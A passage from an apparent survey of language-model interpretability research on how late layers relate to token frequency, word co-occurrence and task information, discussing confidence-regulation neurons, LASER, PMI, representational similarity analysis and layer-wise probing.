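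Unlike a constant vector, neurons in the last layer can respond to uncertainty. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for MLP neurons that adjust the output along the log-frequency direction. To calculate this direction, they took ln f(v) for every token v and subtracted the average. Adding the resulting vector to the logits raises those of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones.

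They then fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed. They repeated this while holding constant the logits' component along the log-frequency direction. If most of the change in loss disappeared, the neuron must have been acting mainly through token frequency. They call such neurons token frequency neurons and found them in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, this direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the clearest examples.

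Pythia 410M's output tended to be closer to the token frequencies in the corpus when the model was less certain, as we would expect from Bayes' rule. Neuron 417 in the last layer moved the output toward those frequencies and lowered the model's confidence. This increased the loss on tokens the model had already predicted correctly. Stolfo and colleagues think such neurons help calibrate the model, which means matching its probabilities to how often its predictions are correct.

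Surprisingly, neuron 417 did this by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. They infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often for their frequency, so bringing it closer to the corpus means lowering their probabilities. Suppose "the" makes up 76% of an imaginary corpus and a model gives it a probability of 0.95. Lowering that to 0.85 moves the prediction closer to the corpus frequencies while making "the" less likely. Distance from the corpus frequencies therefore cannot show on its own that a late layer favours common words. It would be better to also measure the slope of each layer's logits against ln f(v), which estimates *a* directly.

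Another type of neuron in the last layer can produce a similar curve without using frequency. Stolfo and colleagues explain that entropy neurons have large output weights but write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. They make the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number. All the logits shrink together, which makes the probabilities more even but hardly changes the order of the tokens. In GPT-2 Small, switching off entropy neurons changed the distance from the unigram distribution more than switching off token frequency neurons did.

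Halving the logits in the confident example above gives "Canberra" a probability of about 0.68, "Sydney" 0.18 and "the" 0.14, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A frequency shift with a = 0.5 gives "Canberra" much the same probability but reverses the order of the other two. Comparing token rankings would therefore distinguish the two mechanisms, but measuring confidence might not.

Researchers have found entropy neurons in more models than they have found token frequency neurons, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The normalisation step accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B did not have the large output weights that first drew attention to them in GPT-2.

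These neurons can also weaken the effect of information in the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by exact repeats. The model rightly became very confident during the repeat, but one entropy neuron limited that confidence. Preventing the neuron's activity from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the output (its uncertainty) by up to 70%. Disabling the three strongest induction heads, which copy repeated text, returned the neuron's activity to near its level on the original passage.

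Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons affect a model's answer when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. One prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese and then repeated the start of the sentence. Phi-1.5 continued with "English", but when the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average values, it continued with "Japanese".

Such switches were rare. Among Phi-1.5's answers that had followed its learned knowledge, 0.4% switched to the answer in the prompt, compared with 0.2% after fixing random neurons instead. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3%. In Llama-3-8B, the highest such rate reported was 6.2%. The overall effect was stronger than that of about 99% of random neuron sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only 91–92.5% in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. So these late neurons sometimes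 push the model towards learned knowledge over the context, though that knowledge is a specific fact about Kentucky rather than a count of common words.

The mechanism probably also involves more than a few neurons in the last layer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises other work which found that the neurons that handle rare tokens were coordinated but scattered through the network, with no dedicated module. It also cites evidence that induction heads copy rare tokens less reliably, although the copying rule is the same for every token. Frequency can therefore affect performance before the output step.

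### Removing small components from late layers

If a late pull toward common words does get in the way, removing part of a late layer might reveal better answers. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, reported exactly that. Their method, called LASER, uses singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

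Each component of a weight matrix detects one input direction v, writes one output direction u, and has a strength σ. LASER keeps the strongest components of one matrix and deletes the rest, without further training. For each model and dataset, the LASER experiments covered both MLP matrices in every layer, with several amounts of reduction. The best setting was chosen on 20% of the questions and tested on the other 80%.

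The table gives the accuracy before and after, in percent, for five of the eight datasets. The layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer is 27 in GPT-J and 31 in Llama 2 7B.

| Task | GPT-J (6B) | Layer | Llama 2 7B | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing facts (CounterFact) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 27 | 35.6 → 37.6 | 28 |
| Judging claims true or false (FEVER) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 24 | 59.3 → 64.5 | 30 |
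| Gender from a biography | 70.9 → 97.5 | 14 | 75.5 → 88.4 | 24 |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 37.1 → 38.3 | 26 | 44.8 → 63.4 | 28 |
| Multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 27 | 16.5 → 17.2 | 27 |

In Llama 2, the best layer was in the top third of the model for all eight datasets. The same was true for five of the eight in GPT-J, but only two in RoBERTa.

Before LASER, GPT-J had often answered "a", "the" or "of" on the facts that it completed correctly only after the intervention. To find out what the deleted components contributed, Sharma and colleagues kept only those weak components and removed the stronger ones. The model then predicted either similarly common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when the question asked for a language. As the researchers restored the stronger components, the answers turned into frequent words.

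The LASER paper suggests that the matrix encodes several conflicting answers, which combine to give a generic word. The uncertain row in the first table illustrates how this could happen. If the evidence is split between several cities, none of them has a large lead, and even a modest frequency term can make "the" the top prediction. The gains were also largest for facts that rarely occurred in GPT-J's training data, where we would expect the evidence to be weak. But this is an interpretation, since the LASER experiments did not measure whether the deleted components acted along the log-frequency direction.

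The scoring may exaggerate the problem on CounterFact, because GPT-J had to answer in one token. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) gives an example from another model, Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. LASER changed these to 0.027 and 0.300. However, the unmodified model went on to write "the north of Spain", which names the right country. It also gave "Spain" immediately when the prompt ended in "in the country of".

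Accuracy also rose in the tests on claims and biographies, which compared only a fixed set of possible answers. "The" was never a candidate in these tests, so their gains can't come from format or simply from making common function words less likely. They fit better with the deleted components favouring wrong answers of the right type.

Chen and colleagues also built a small model in which they could trace the competing answers. They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by a token that the model could identify from earlier in the sequence, and half the time by a fixed noise token. The model learned to give each a probability of about 50%, which matched its training data. When they removed the MLP from the second layer, the probability of the token from the context rose to about 98%. The MLP had stored the bigram of the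 trigger followed by the noise token, while attention supplied the answer from the context.

Removing the late MLP brought the answer back, so the MLP had outweighed the task information without erasing it. The competing signal was an association with the preceding token, so this kind of evidence supports a late pull toward bigrams more directly than one toward overall token frequency. Many other late components in a pretrained model do different jobs. They include neurons that suppress particular tokens, which *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) associates with the last stage of prediction.

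The deleted components have some use, since LASER raised GPT-J's perplexity on text like its training data from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. When identifying gender, GPT-J's accuracy rose by more than 26 points, but its loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20. As in the three-token example, a real model's top answers can improve while its probabilities get worse.

Low-rank approximation also doesn't help in general. When *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) cut Llama-3-8B to 90% of its parameters, accuracy on open factual questions fell from 29.0% to 19.6%, even with ranks chosen to limit the damage. This isn't a failed replication of LASER, because it compressed matrices across the model, while LASER edits one chosen matrix. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) extends LASER for compression and also chooses a separate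 rank for each layer, because reducing every layer equally can damage the sensitive ones.

Tests on somewhat newer models suggest that LASER helps most when the prompt contains little guidance. Chen and colleagues applied it to grade-school maths problems and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. With one example, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 66.1% in Phi-3 and from 44.7% to 46.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. With eight examples, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3% in Phi-3 and from 56.0% to 53.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The same kind of intervention can therefore remove interference or useful computation on the same task, depending on the prompt.

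## Comparing each layer's geometry with word co-occurrence

Statement 2 holds if similarities between words in the upper layers follow co-occurrence in the corpus more closely than those in the middle layers do. To test this, we need a measure of co-occurrence and a way to compare it with a model's internal vectors.

### Measuring co-occurrence against chance

Raw counts are a poor measure, because almost every noun often occurs near "the". Pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

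PMI(w, c) = ln( P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ) = ln( #(w, c) · N / (#(w) · #(c)) )

Here #(w, c) is the number of times word w occurs near word c, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for each word, and N is the total number of pairs. The counts below are made up for illustration.

| | snow | beach | the | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| February | 15 | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| July | 5 | 35 | 60 | 100 |
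| Total | 50 | 50 | 150 | 250 |

"January" and "snow" would occur together 100 × 50 / 250 = 20 times by chance. They occur together 30 times, so their PMI is ln(30/20) ≈ 0.41. For "January" and "beach" it is ln(10/20) ≈ −0.69. "The" is the most common neighbour of all three months, but its PMI with each of them is exactly zero. "February" has half as many counts as "January" but the same three PMI values.

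Positive PMI (PPMI) replaces negative values with zero, including the minus infinity that PMI gives pairs that never occur together. The PPMI rows are (0.41, 0, 0) for both January and February, and (0, 0.56, 0) for July. The cosine similarity is therefore 1 between January and February and 0 between January and July. With raw counts, January and July would have a similarity of 0.87, mostly because of "the".

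PMI therefore removes most of the effect of token frequency, which was the subject of statement 1. A layer's geometry can follow co-occurrence closely even if the layer does not favour common words.

### Comparing similarities instead of vectors

A hidden state may contain 4,096 numbers and a word vector built from co-occurrence only 300, so we can't compare them directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead measures how similar words are to each other within each space, then compares the two sets of similarities.

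We take one layer's vector for each word and compute the cosine similarity of every pair. We keep only the upper triangle of the resulting similarity matrix, because the lower triangle repeats it and the diagonal compares each word with itself. We do the same for the co-occurrence vectors, then calculate the correlation between the two lists of similarities. For example, suppose a layer gives similarities of 0.8 for January and February, 0.3 for January and July, and 0.1 for February and July. If the PPMI similarities for the same pairs are 1, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.96.

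Hidden states also need mean-centring, which means subtracting the average vector over the whole vocabulary from each one, because they often share a large component unrelated to the individual word. Suppose the average is (10, 0, 0), and two words have the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, although the parts specific to each word are orthogonal. Another pair, (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3), has a similarity of 0.92 only because these words lie further from the average. After mean-centring, both pairs have a similarity of 0.

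Mean-centring removes any constant vector that a layer adds to every word's hidden state, so RSA on centred states cannot detect a uniform shift toward frequent tokens.

### Eight models and 5,000 nouns

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) applies RSA at every layer of eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4. It uses 5,000 frequent English nouns and estimates each correlation from 500,000 pairs. The comparison closest to statement 2 uses FastText, a set of word vectors trained on web text to reflect which words occur near one another.

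They extracted each noun's hidden states in four ways. One averaged the states from 50 natural sentences containing the noun. The other three used word-focused prompts, which were the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" and two sets of instructions for word-association tasks.

The match with FastText depended on the prompt. They also measured it by nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of a noun's closest neighbours that two spaces have in common. The eight models have 28 to 42 layers, about 36 on average. With word-focused prompts, overlap with the comparison spaces typically peaked around layers 8 to 12, roughly a quarter to a third of the way up the average model, while with natural sentences, overlap with FastText peaked around layer 24, about two-thirds of the way up.

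With word-focused prompts, the match with co-occurrence falls toward the output, which contradicts statement 2. With natural sentences, it rises through the middle layers and falls only after about two-thirds of the depth. This gives statement 2 some support if it compares middle and upper layers, but not if it is about the last layer. Schiekiera and colleagues report where the match peaks but not its value at the final layer, so the fall after the peak could be small.

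The late peak may come from ordinary next-token prediction. After "What is the meaning of the word coffee", the next token is a question mark, as it would be for any other noun. Since upper layers increasingly represent the next token, they probably keep little information about coffee. In natural sentences, the next word does depend on the noun, so averaging 50 upper-layer states could partly recover which words tend to follow it. Schiekiera and colleagues instead suggest that averaging over sentences mixes senses and topics, which dilutes the signal from the word itself. A prompt that focused on the noun but had a noun-dependent continuation would help to separate the two explanations.

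The overall match with FastText was weak. The correlation averaged 0.20 across layers, models and prompts, so the two sets of similarities share about 4% of their variance. It was 0.15 with natural sentences and 0.21 with the other prompts. The local match was clearer. On average, 15% of a noun's five nearest neighbours were the same in both spaces, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance.

Part of the weakness may come from FastText itself. It gives each word a single vector for all its senses, and it uses parts of words as well as whole words, so spelling can affect its similarities. It was also trained on a different corpus from the models. PPMI values computed from a model's own training text would provide a fairer test of statement 2.

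Each model's similarities matched those of other language models much better than they matched FastText's. For each model, Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the similarities over all layers of the other seven. This consensus correlated at 0.74 with the model's own layers, compared with 0.11 for similarities from BERT's final layer. Language models therefore share a good deal of structure that FastText does not capture, though some of it could still come from co-occurrence in forms that FastText misses.

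A consensus over all layers also hides changes with depth. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared the nearest neighbours of whole texts in 24 models. Neighbours changed from layer to layer within a model but were similar at matching depths of different models. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had seven of their ten nearest neighbours in common. Many of these texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of the Llama model, close to the output, shared none of layer 10's neighbours. Wolfram and Schein found no superficial feature linking layer 30's neighbours, so in this one example the obvious surface pattern was in the lower layer.

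### PPMI from a model's answers

Schiekiera and colleagues also report results for "PPMI-weighted" similarities, but they calculated these PPMI values from the models' answers in word-association tasks, not from a corpus. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun with 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related. In free association, it named any five associated words. Across both tasks and all eight models, they collected more than 17.5 million trials.

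They counted how often each model gave each response to each noun, then applied the PPMI formula to the counts. The result describes a model's behaviour, which may differ from the corpus. Forced-choice answers were so specific to each model that a simple classifier could identify with 99.96% accuracy which of the eight models had produced a noun's similarity profile.

Similarities from forced-choice answers correlated with the hidden states at 0.43 on average, about twice as high as FastText. Those from free association correlated at only 0.18. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse data, because free-association answers are spread over a large vocabulary, so two nouns rarely share many of them.

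The forced-choice match also varied with the prompt, peaking at around 30% of the depth with word-focused prompts and 72% with natural sentences. The apparent second peak at layer 42 comes from averaging the models by layer number, and only Gemma 2 9B has that many layers. Even a reliable late peak in this measure would show only that upper layers resemble the model's own judgements of relatedness, not that they return to corpus counts.

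### How word vectors come to contain PMI

Simple models trained only on word co-occurrence show that it contains a lot of information. So even if a better test found that upper layers follow co-occurrence closely, it would not follow that they hold only shallow associations.

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what one version of word2vec learns. This version, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word a vector w and each context word a vector c. Training raises the dot product x = w · c for pairs that occur together in the corpus and lowers it for pairs with a randomly drawn context. With k random contexts for every real one, the total objective for a single pair is

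#(w, c) · ln σ(x) + k · (#(w) · #(c) / N) · ln σ(−x)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

e^x = #(w, c) · N / (k · #(w) · #(c)), so x = PMI(w, c) − ln k

In the table of months, "January" and "snow" have 30 real pairs and, with k = 1, 20 expected random pairs. Their best dot product is ln(30/20) ≈ 0.41, which is their PMI. Training therefore amounts to splitting a table of PMI values, shifted by a constant, into two smaller tables of vectors.

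The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its ideal value independently. With fewer dimensions, the vectors approximate the table and fit frequent pairs most accurately. The proof covers only this training method, so it doesn't establish that FastText vectors contain exactly the same information. Still, the result explains why co-occurrence can represent meaning. Words such as "car" and "truck" appear near similar words, so they receive similar vectors even if they seldom appear in the same sentence.

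### Circles and maps from pair counts

Earlier researchers found that language models arrange the months in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this shape from a regularity in co-occurrence counts. How often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February co-occur about as strongly as June and July.

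If this held exactly, each row of the months' PMI table would be the row above it shifted by one place. The main directions of variation in such a table are sine and cosine waves. When neighbouring months co-occur most, the slowest waves come first, and the first two give month m (counting from 0 to 11) the position

( cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12) )

This is a circle with 30 degrees between neighbouring months.

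Real text comes close to this. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the co-occurrence of month names in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The distance between two months in the year explained 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of word vectors built from the same text, compared with 0.35 after they shuffled the month names.

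Karkada and colleagues found a similar circle in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. The same theory predicts that historical years should form a curve and that the main directions for US states should vary smoothly across the map, and both patterns appeared in Gemma. Some other features of the hidden states came from how the model splits text into tokens. One direction separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from other states. Years ending in the same digits also had similar hidden states, because the model reads each digit as a separate token.

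The mathematics describes word-embedding models, so the case for extending it to transformers depends on these comparisons. Storan and colleagues extend it to musical chords and to stars and other objects in the sky. The positions of the objects in the sky form a spherical pattern in five of seven language models. Storan and colleagues too only suggest that the models' hidden states might follow the same rule.

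The word "May" is both a month and a common verb, which distorts its place on the circle of months in ordinary word vectors. When the prompt was "May" alone, the distortion remained throughout Gemma's layers. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded and the circle became more regular with depth. The raw co-occurrence counts for "may" include its use as a verb, so the model was using the context to move away from those counts. Someone who measured only the fit to the ideal circle might mistake this for a return to co-occurrence statistics in the upper layers.

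### Co-occurrence without memorisation

Karkada and colleagues also tested how much the circle depends on how often the months occur with each other. They edited the Wikipedia co-occurrence table so that each pair of months occurred together as often as chance predicts, then built word vectors from the edited table. When the vectors had 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

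The information about the order of the months came from how often each month occurs with other words. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Many small associations like these place each month in the year. A table containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order. The numbers from "one" to "seventeen" didn't help, because their use doesn't vary with the season.

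This result separates co-occurrence from memorisation, which depends on particular training items. The order of the months survived the deletion of every direct association between them, so it did not depend on any sentence that listed them. It came from weak evidence spread across thousands of other words. However, the experiment edited a table for word vectors, and nobody has shown that the circle in a language model would survive retraining without the sentences that list the months, though the model would still have many seasonal words to learn from.

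A close match with co-occurrence is therefore no evidence that a layer holds memorised text. Pair counts also discard word order, so they are poorly suited to storing a passage. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes associations such as "bird" with "flew" as a way for models to go beyond memorised sequences.

They also derived what a transformer without MLPs learns at the start of training. Its weights are close to combinations of three corpus statistics: which token follows which, which tokens are interchangeable, and which tokens appear earlier in the same context. The formulas are the same for every layer, and the layers become different only later in training. This counts against a special link between upper layers and co-occurrence, at least at the start of training.

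Trained transformers still retain some of this connection through attention. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured the average attention from each token type to each other type over a corpus and found that these averages correlated strongly with co-occurrence. They then replaced the model's attention with these averages, kept its MLPs, and calculated from the input embeddings how each token's average hidden state should change from layer to layer. This reproduced the actual path in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. Using co-occurrence counts instead of the attention averages predicted the path less well, so even a token's average position depends on what the model has learned to attend to.

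They then replaced the attention of partly trained Pythia models with its average over the corpus. Early in training, this did not change the loss. A gap between the original and modified models' losses appeared around the time the models developed induction heads, and it grew as hidden states came to depend more on their context.

### What pair counts cannot settle

Co-occurrence counts ignore word order, which makes them useful for generalisation but also limits them. Karkada and colleagues counted words before and after a target in the same way, as is usual for word vectors. Taken on their own, "Sydney beat Canberra" and "Canberra beat Sydney" add the same counts to the table, so it is impossible to work out from the table who won.

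The months have the same problem, because April and June are both one month from May and an ideal table gives them the same PMI with it. Reversing the calendar would leave every distance between months unchanged, so the circle shows which months are neighbours but not which way time runs. To complete "The month before May is", a model must use the word "before" as well as the positions of the months. Replacing "before" with "after" changes the answer from April to June without changing how often any two months occur together in the corpus.

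Handling a condition stated in the prompt, such as a negation or a rule that applies only there, also requires computation that depends on the context. Adler and colleagues argue that a corpus average over pairs of tokens cannot, in principle, provide that computation. In their tests, attention heads departed further from their average behaviour when a prompt relied more on information it contained. Models that learn only the association between two names can also fail on questions with such conditions, as in the negation test by Zhang and colleagues.

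However, an upper layer could match co-occurrence well and still contain the answer to "The month before May is". The months could keep their circular arrangement while a small extra component of the hidden state separated "before" from "after". RSA on single nouns would not detect that component or its loss, because it never compares two prompts that contain the same noun but require different answers.

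## Checking whether task information is lost near the output

Statement 3 is that upper layers carry less task information than middle layers. The evidence seems mixed. Middle layers usually work best when researchers take hidden states out of a model and use them for another purpose, such as sorting documents. But when researchers follow a model as it answers a question, it often reaches an answer only in the upper layers.

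### Middle layers give better embeddings

An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. Software uses embeddings to sort, group and search documents, and often takes them from a model's last layer. Skean and colleagues tested whether the last layer is the best source. They took embeddings from every layer of Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba (a language model that reads text in order without attention), leaving the models' weights unchanged. They also included LLM2Vec models, which are fine-tuned to produce embeddings and let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They scored each layer on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, which involved assigning texts to categories, grouping similar texts or ranking texts by relevance.

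On nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer scored higher than the last layer. The best intermediate layer led by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and it was often about halfway up the model.

This supports statement 3, with two reservations. In a model with 24 layers, the best of the 23 earlier layers would probably score slightly higher than the last even if all the layers were equally good. That might explain a gain of 2 points, but hardly one of 16. The baseline is also the last layer alone, so a sudden drop at the top would give the same figure as a steady decline over the upper third.

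Skean and colleagues repeated the comparison on five image models, scoring each layer on how well it classified photographs. In four of them, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The exception was AIM, whose accuracy peaked in its intermediate layers. AIM learns to predict the next patch of an image from the patches before it, much as a language model predicts the next token.

They conclude that this kind of prediction causes the peak. But the five models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction type. BERT, which fills in blanks, also has intermediate layers that outperform its last one. AIM processes image patches rather than words, so a decline near the output doesn't require a return to word frequencies, though it could still involve a return to the statistics of image patches.

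The same work links the peak to compression, which it measures with a type of entropy. Take the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt, and let pᵢ be the share of their total squared length that lies along each of their main directions. Then

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If three tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length, each share is 1/3 and S is ln 3, or about 1.10. If one direction accounts for 98% of the total and two others for 1% each, S is 0.11. In Pythia 410M, this entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model filtering out unnecessary detail.

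The dip can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mamba's entropy changes much less with depth and its intermediate layers still give better embeddings than its last. Low entropy also doesn't mean information is lost. In the second example, the three tokens can still differ along the two small directions.

### Trained classifiers find a plateau

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found much less of a decline. They trained a small classifier on the hidden states of every layer in five models (OPT, Pythia, OLMo, Mistral and Llama 3), each with 32 layers and 6.5 to 8 billion parameters.

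Some tasks concerned the surface of a sentence, such as its length. In others, which required grammar or meaning, the classifier had to detect whether a sentence was well formed, whether it was coherent, or whether it described two events in a plausible order. Two further tasks, closer to practical use, were to detect whether a film review was positive and whether an online comment was toxic.

Accuracy on sentence length fell with depth. Accuracy on grammar, meaning, film reviews and toxic comments rose until the middle layers and then generally stayed level up to the output. So in these models, statement 3 is true for sentence length but not for sentiment.

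Another surface task was to detect whether particular words occurred in the sentence. Accuracy fell after the first few layers, then tended to rise again in later ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the hidden state again encodes specific words as the model prepares its output.

The same models do have a mid-depth peak in a geometric measure called intrinsic dimension. This is roughly the number of independent ways in which hidden states vary from one text to the next. If the states fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the number of neighbours within distance r of a given state grows as r^d. Suppose μ is the distance to its 2k-th nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its k-th. Then

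μ ≈ 2^(1/d), so d ≈ ln 2 / ln μ

A ratio of 1.41 gives two dimensions, and 1.07 gives about ten. Cheng and colleagues fitted the full distribution of these ratios, using the state at the last token of each text. They found a dimension on the order of ten, although each state contains 4,096 numbers.

In most of the models, the peak started around layer 6 or 7 and was largely over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The classifiers for grammar, meaning, sentiment and toxicity reached roughly their best accuracy during the peak. In OPT, both the peak and the best accuracy came late, which suggests that the two are connected. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the texts, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Shuffling preserves how often each token occurs, so the peak must depend on how the words fit together.

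After the peak, accuracy mostly did not fall, even though the dimension did. A mid-depth peak in a geometric measure is therefore poor evidence that the upper layers have lost task information.

### The profile depends on which token researchers read

Word counts are little help in completing an abstract pattern, so a decline in task information near the output would be harder to dismiss on such a task. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models 400 puzzles based on eight patterns, such as ABCDDCBA. One puzzle was "star star star guitar star star star ?", with four words to choose from. The models had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, so some were much larger than those in most layer-by-layer studies.

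They used RSA to compare each layer with an ideal arrangement, in which puzzles with the same pattern have identical states and puzzles with different patterns are as far apart as possible. In every model, the match was poor in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined toward the output. The peak was at 47.5% of the depth on average.

However, these measurements come from the tokens in the puzzle sequence, not from the position where the model gives its answer. The answer position collects information from earlier tokens through attention. Once it has received the pattern from them in a middle layer, the answer no longer depends on those tokens keeping the pattern in higher layers, and the upper layers at their positions can be used mainly to predict the next token.

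The three largest models chose the right answer in 75% to 82% of the puzzles, compared with 25% for guessing. Information about the pattern must therefore have reached the output at the answer position, even though it had faded from the tokens of the sequence.

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested the effect of position more directly. The first experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, and very short texts such as "An apple". Bogdan used linear classifiers to predict 20 features of 300 objects, such as whether the object is edible. Accuracy peaked between layers 2 and 7, fell, and rose again slightly in the last few layers. Accuracy peaked later, around layers 8 to 12, for relations between two objects, such as "church" and "organ", and around layers 10 to 15 for analogies between two pairs of words.

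Bogdan then added about 100 words of unrelated filler after each text and read the hidden state at the last word of the filler. The classifiers still did considerably better than chance, but they now worked best in deeper layers. Only the position had changed, so a layer that seems to have lost some information at one token may hold plenty of it at another.

In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, classifiers for relations and analogies did best around layers 12 to 16, got worse, and did well again around layers 25 to 33. These two peaks were clearer in what each layer's attention and MLP blocks added than in the running sum, so the dip between them doesn't mean the model had lost the information. When filler followed the text, information in the running sum was easiest to read around layer 35. All these peaks are in the lower half of the model, as we would expect if the pattern in small models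 carries over to larger ones. But some of the datasets were small (60 word pairs and 50 analogies), and nobody seems to have replicated the double peak.

### Choosing an answer in the upper layers

Gupta and colleagues found that models seem to make their decisions in late layers. If upper layers lost the information needed for a decision, models should decide lower down. The team gave models four tasks, each with a fixed set of possible answers. These included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with options A to D, and SST, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt contained four worked examples. The team used the tuned lens to rank the possible answers at every layer.

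In roughly the first half of the models' layers, the valid options rose from low in the vocabulary ranking to the top ranks. In the second half, they changed places with one another. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading option on MMLU changed repeatedly, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer.

Cheng and colleagues could read sentiment from the middle layers of the same Pythia model using trained classifiers. Their result differs from the lens result because a classifier can use any direction in the hidden state that separates good reviews from bad ones, while the lens detects an answer only once the state favours the word "positive" or "negative" as the next token. Both results make sense if the model has computed the sentiment by its middle layers and turns it into a word in higher layers.

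Gupta and colleagues also tested the two phases without a lens. They used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a film review and saved the hidden state at the last position before the answer. Then they ran it on an MMLU question, replaced the state at the same layer with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers.

When they patched an early layer, the model still answered the MMLU question with a letter, because the remaining layers could still collect the options from the rest of the prompt, which the patch had not changed. When they patched a later layer, the model answered the multiple-choice question with "positive" or "negative". The change happened close to the layer where the tuned lens showed the valid options filling the top ranks, which supports the lens's timing of the first phase.

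The patch also shows that the upper-layer state at the answer position contains enough task information to override the question in the prompt. But it shows only which *set* of answers the output will come from. To find out when the model chooses an answer within that set, we could patch between two MMLU questions with different answers, say B and D, and look for the layer from which the output follows the copied state. Without this test, the evidence that the choice happens late comes from the tuned lens, which may miss a choice that the model has made but not yet turned into a letter.

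### Other explanations for a late decline

A return to corpus statistics ("corpus drift") would make embeddings and classifiers perform worse near the output. At least five other mechanisms would do the same, and more than one of them may be involved. Each leads to a prediction that corpus drift does not.

| Explanation | Why scores fall near the output | What would distinguish it from corpus drift |
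|---|---|---|
| Preparing the next token | The hidden state keeps what helps to predict the next token and loses the rest | Scores recover when the prompt makes the answer the next token |
| Removing used features | Late neurons cancel features that the model has already used | The feature disappears, but the model's answer stays right |
| Geometry | A few large directions dominate the distances between states | Rescaling the directions restores the scores |
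| Token position | The information is at another token, or averaging over tokens dilutes it | Scores stay high at another position in the same layer |
| Hard to read | The information is in a form that a linear probe can't use | A more flexible probe recovers it |

The results from Pinier and colleagues and from Bogdan already show that token position matters. The evidence for the other four varies.

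### Preparing the next token

Voita and colleagues provided early evidence for this explanation. They trained three transformers of the same type on the same data, one to predict the next token, one to fill in blanks, and one to encode sentences for translation. For each layer, they estimated the mutual information between a token and its hidden state, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the token. Hidden states are lists of continuous numbers, so the researchers grouped 5 million states into 10,000 clusters and measured how well the clusters predicted the tokens.

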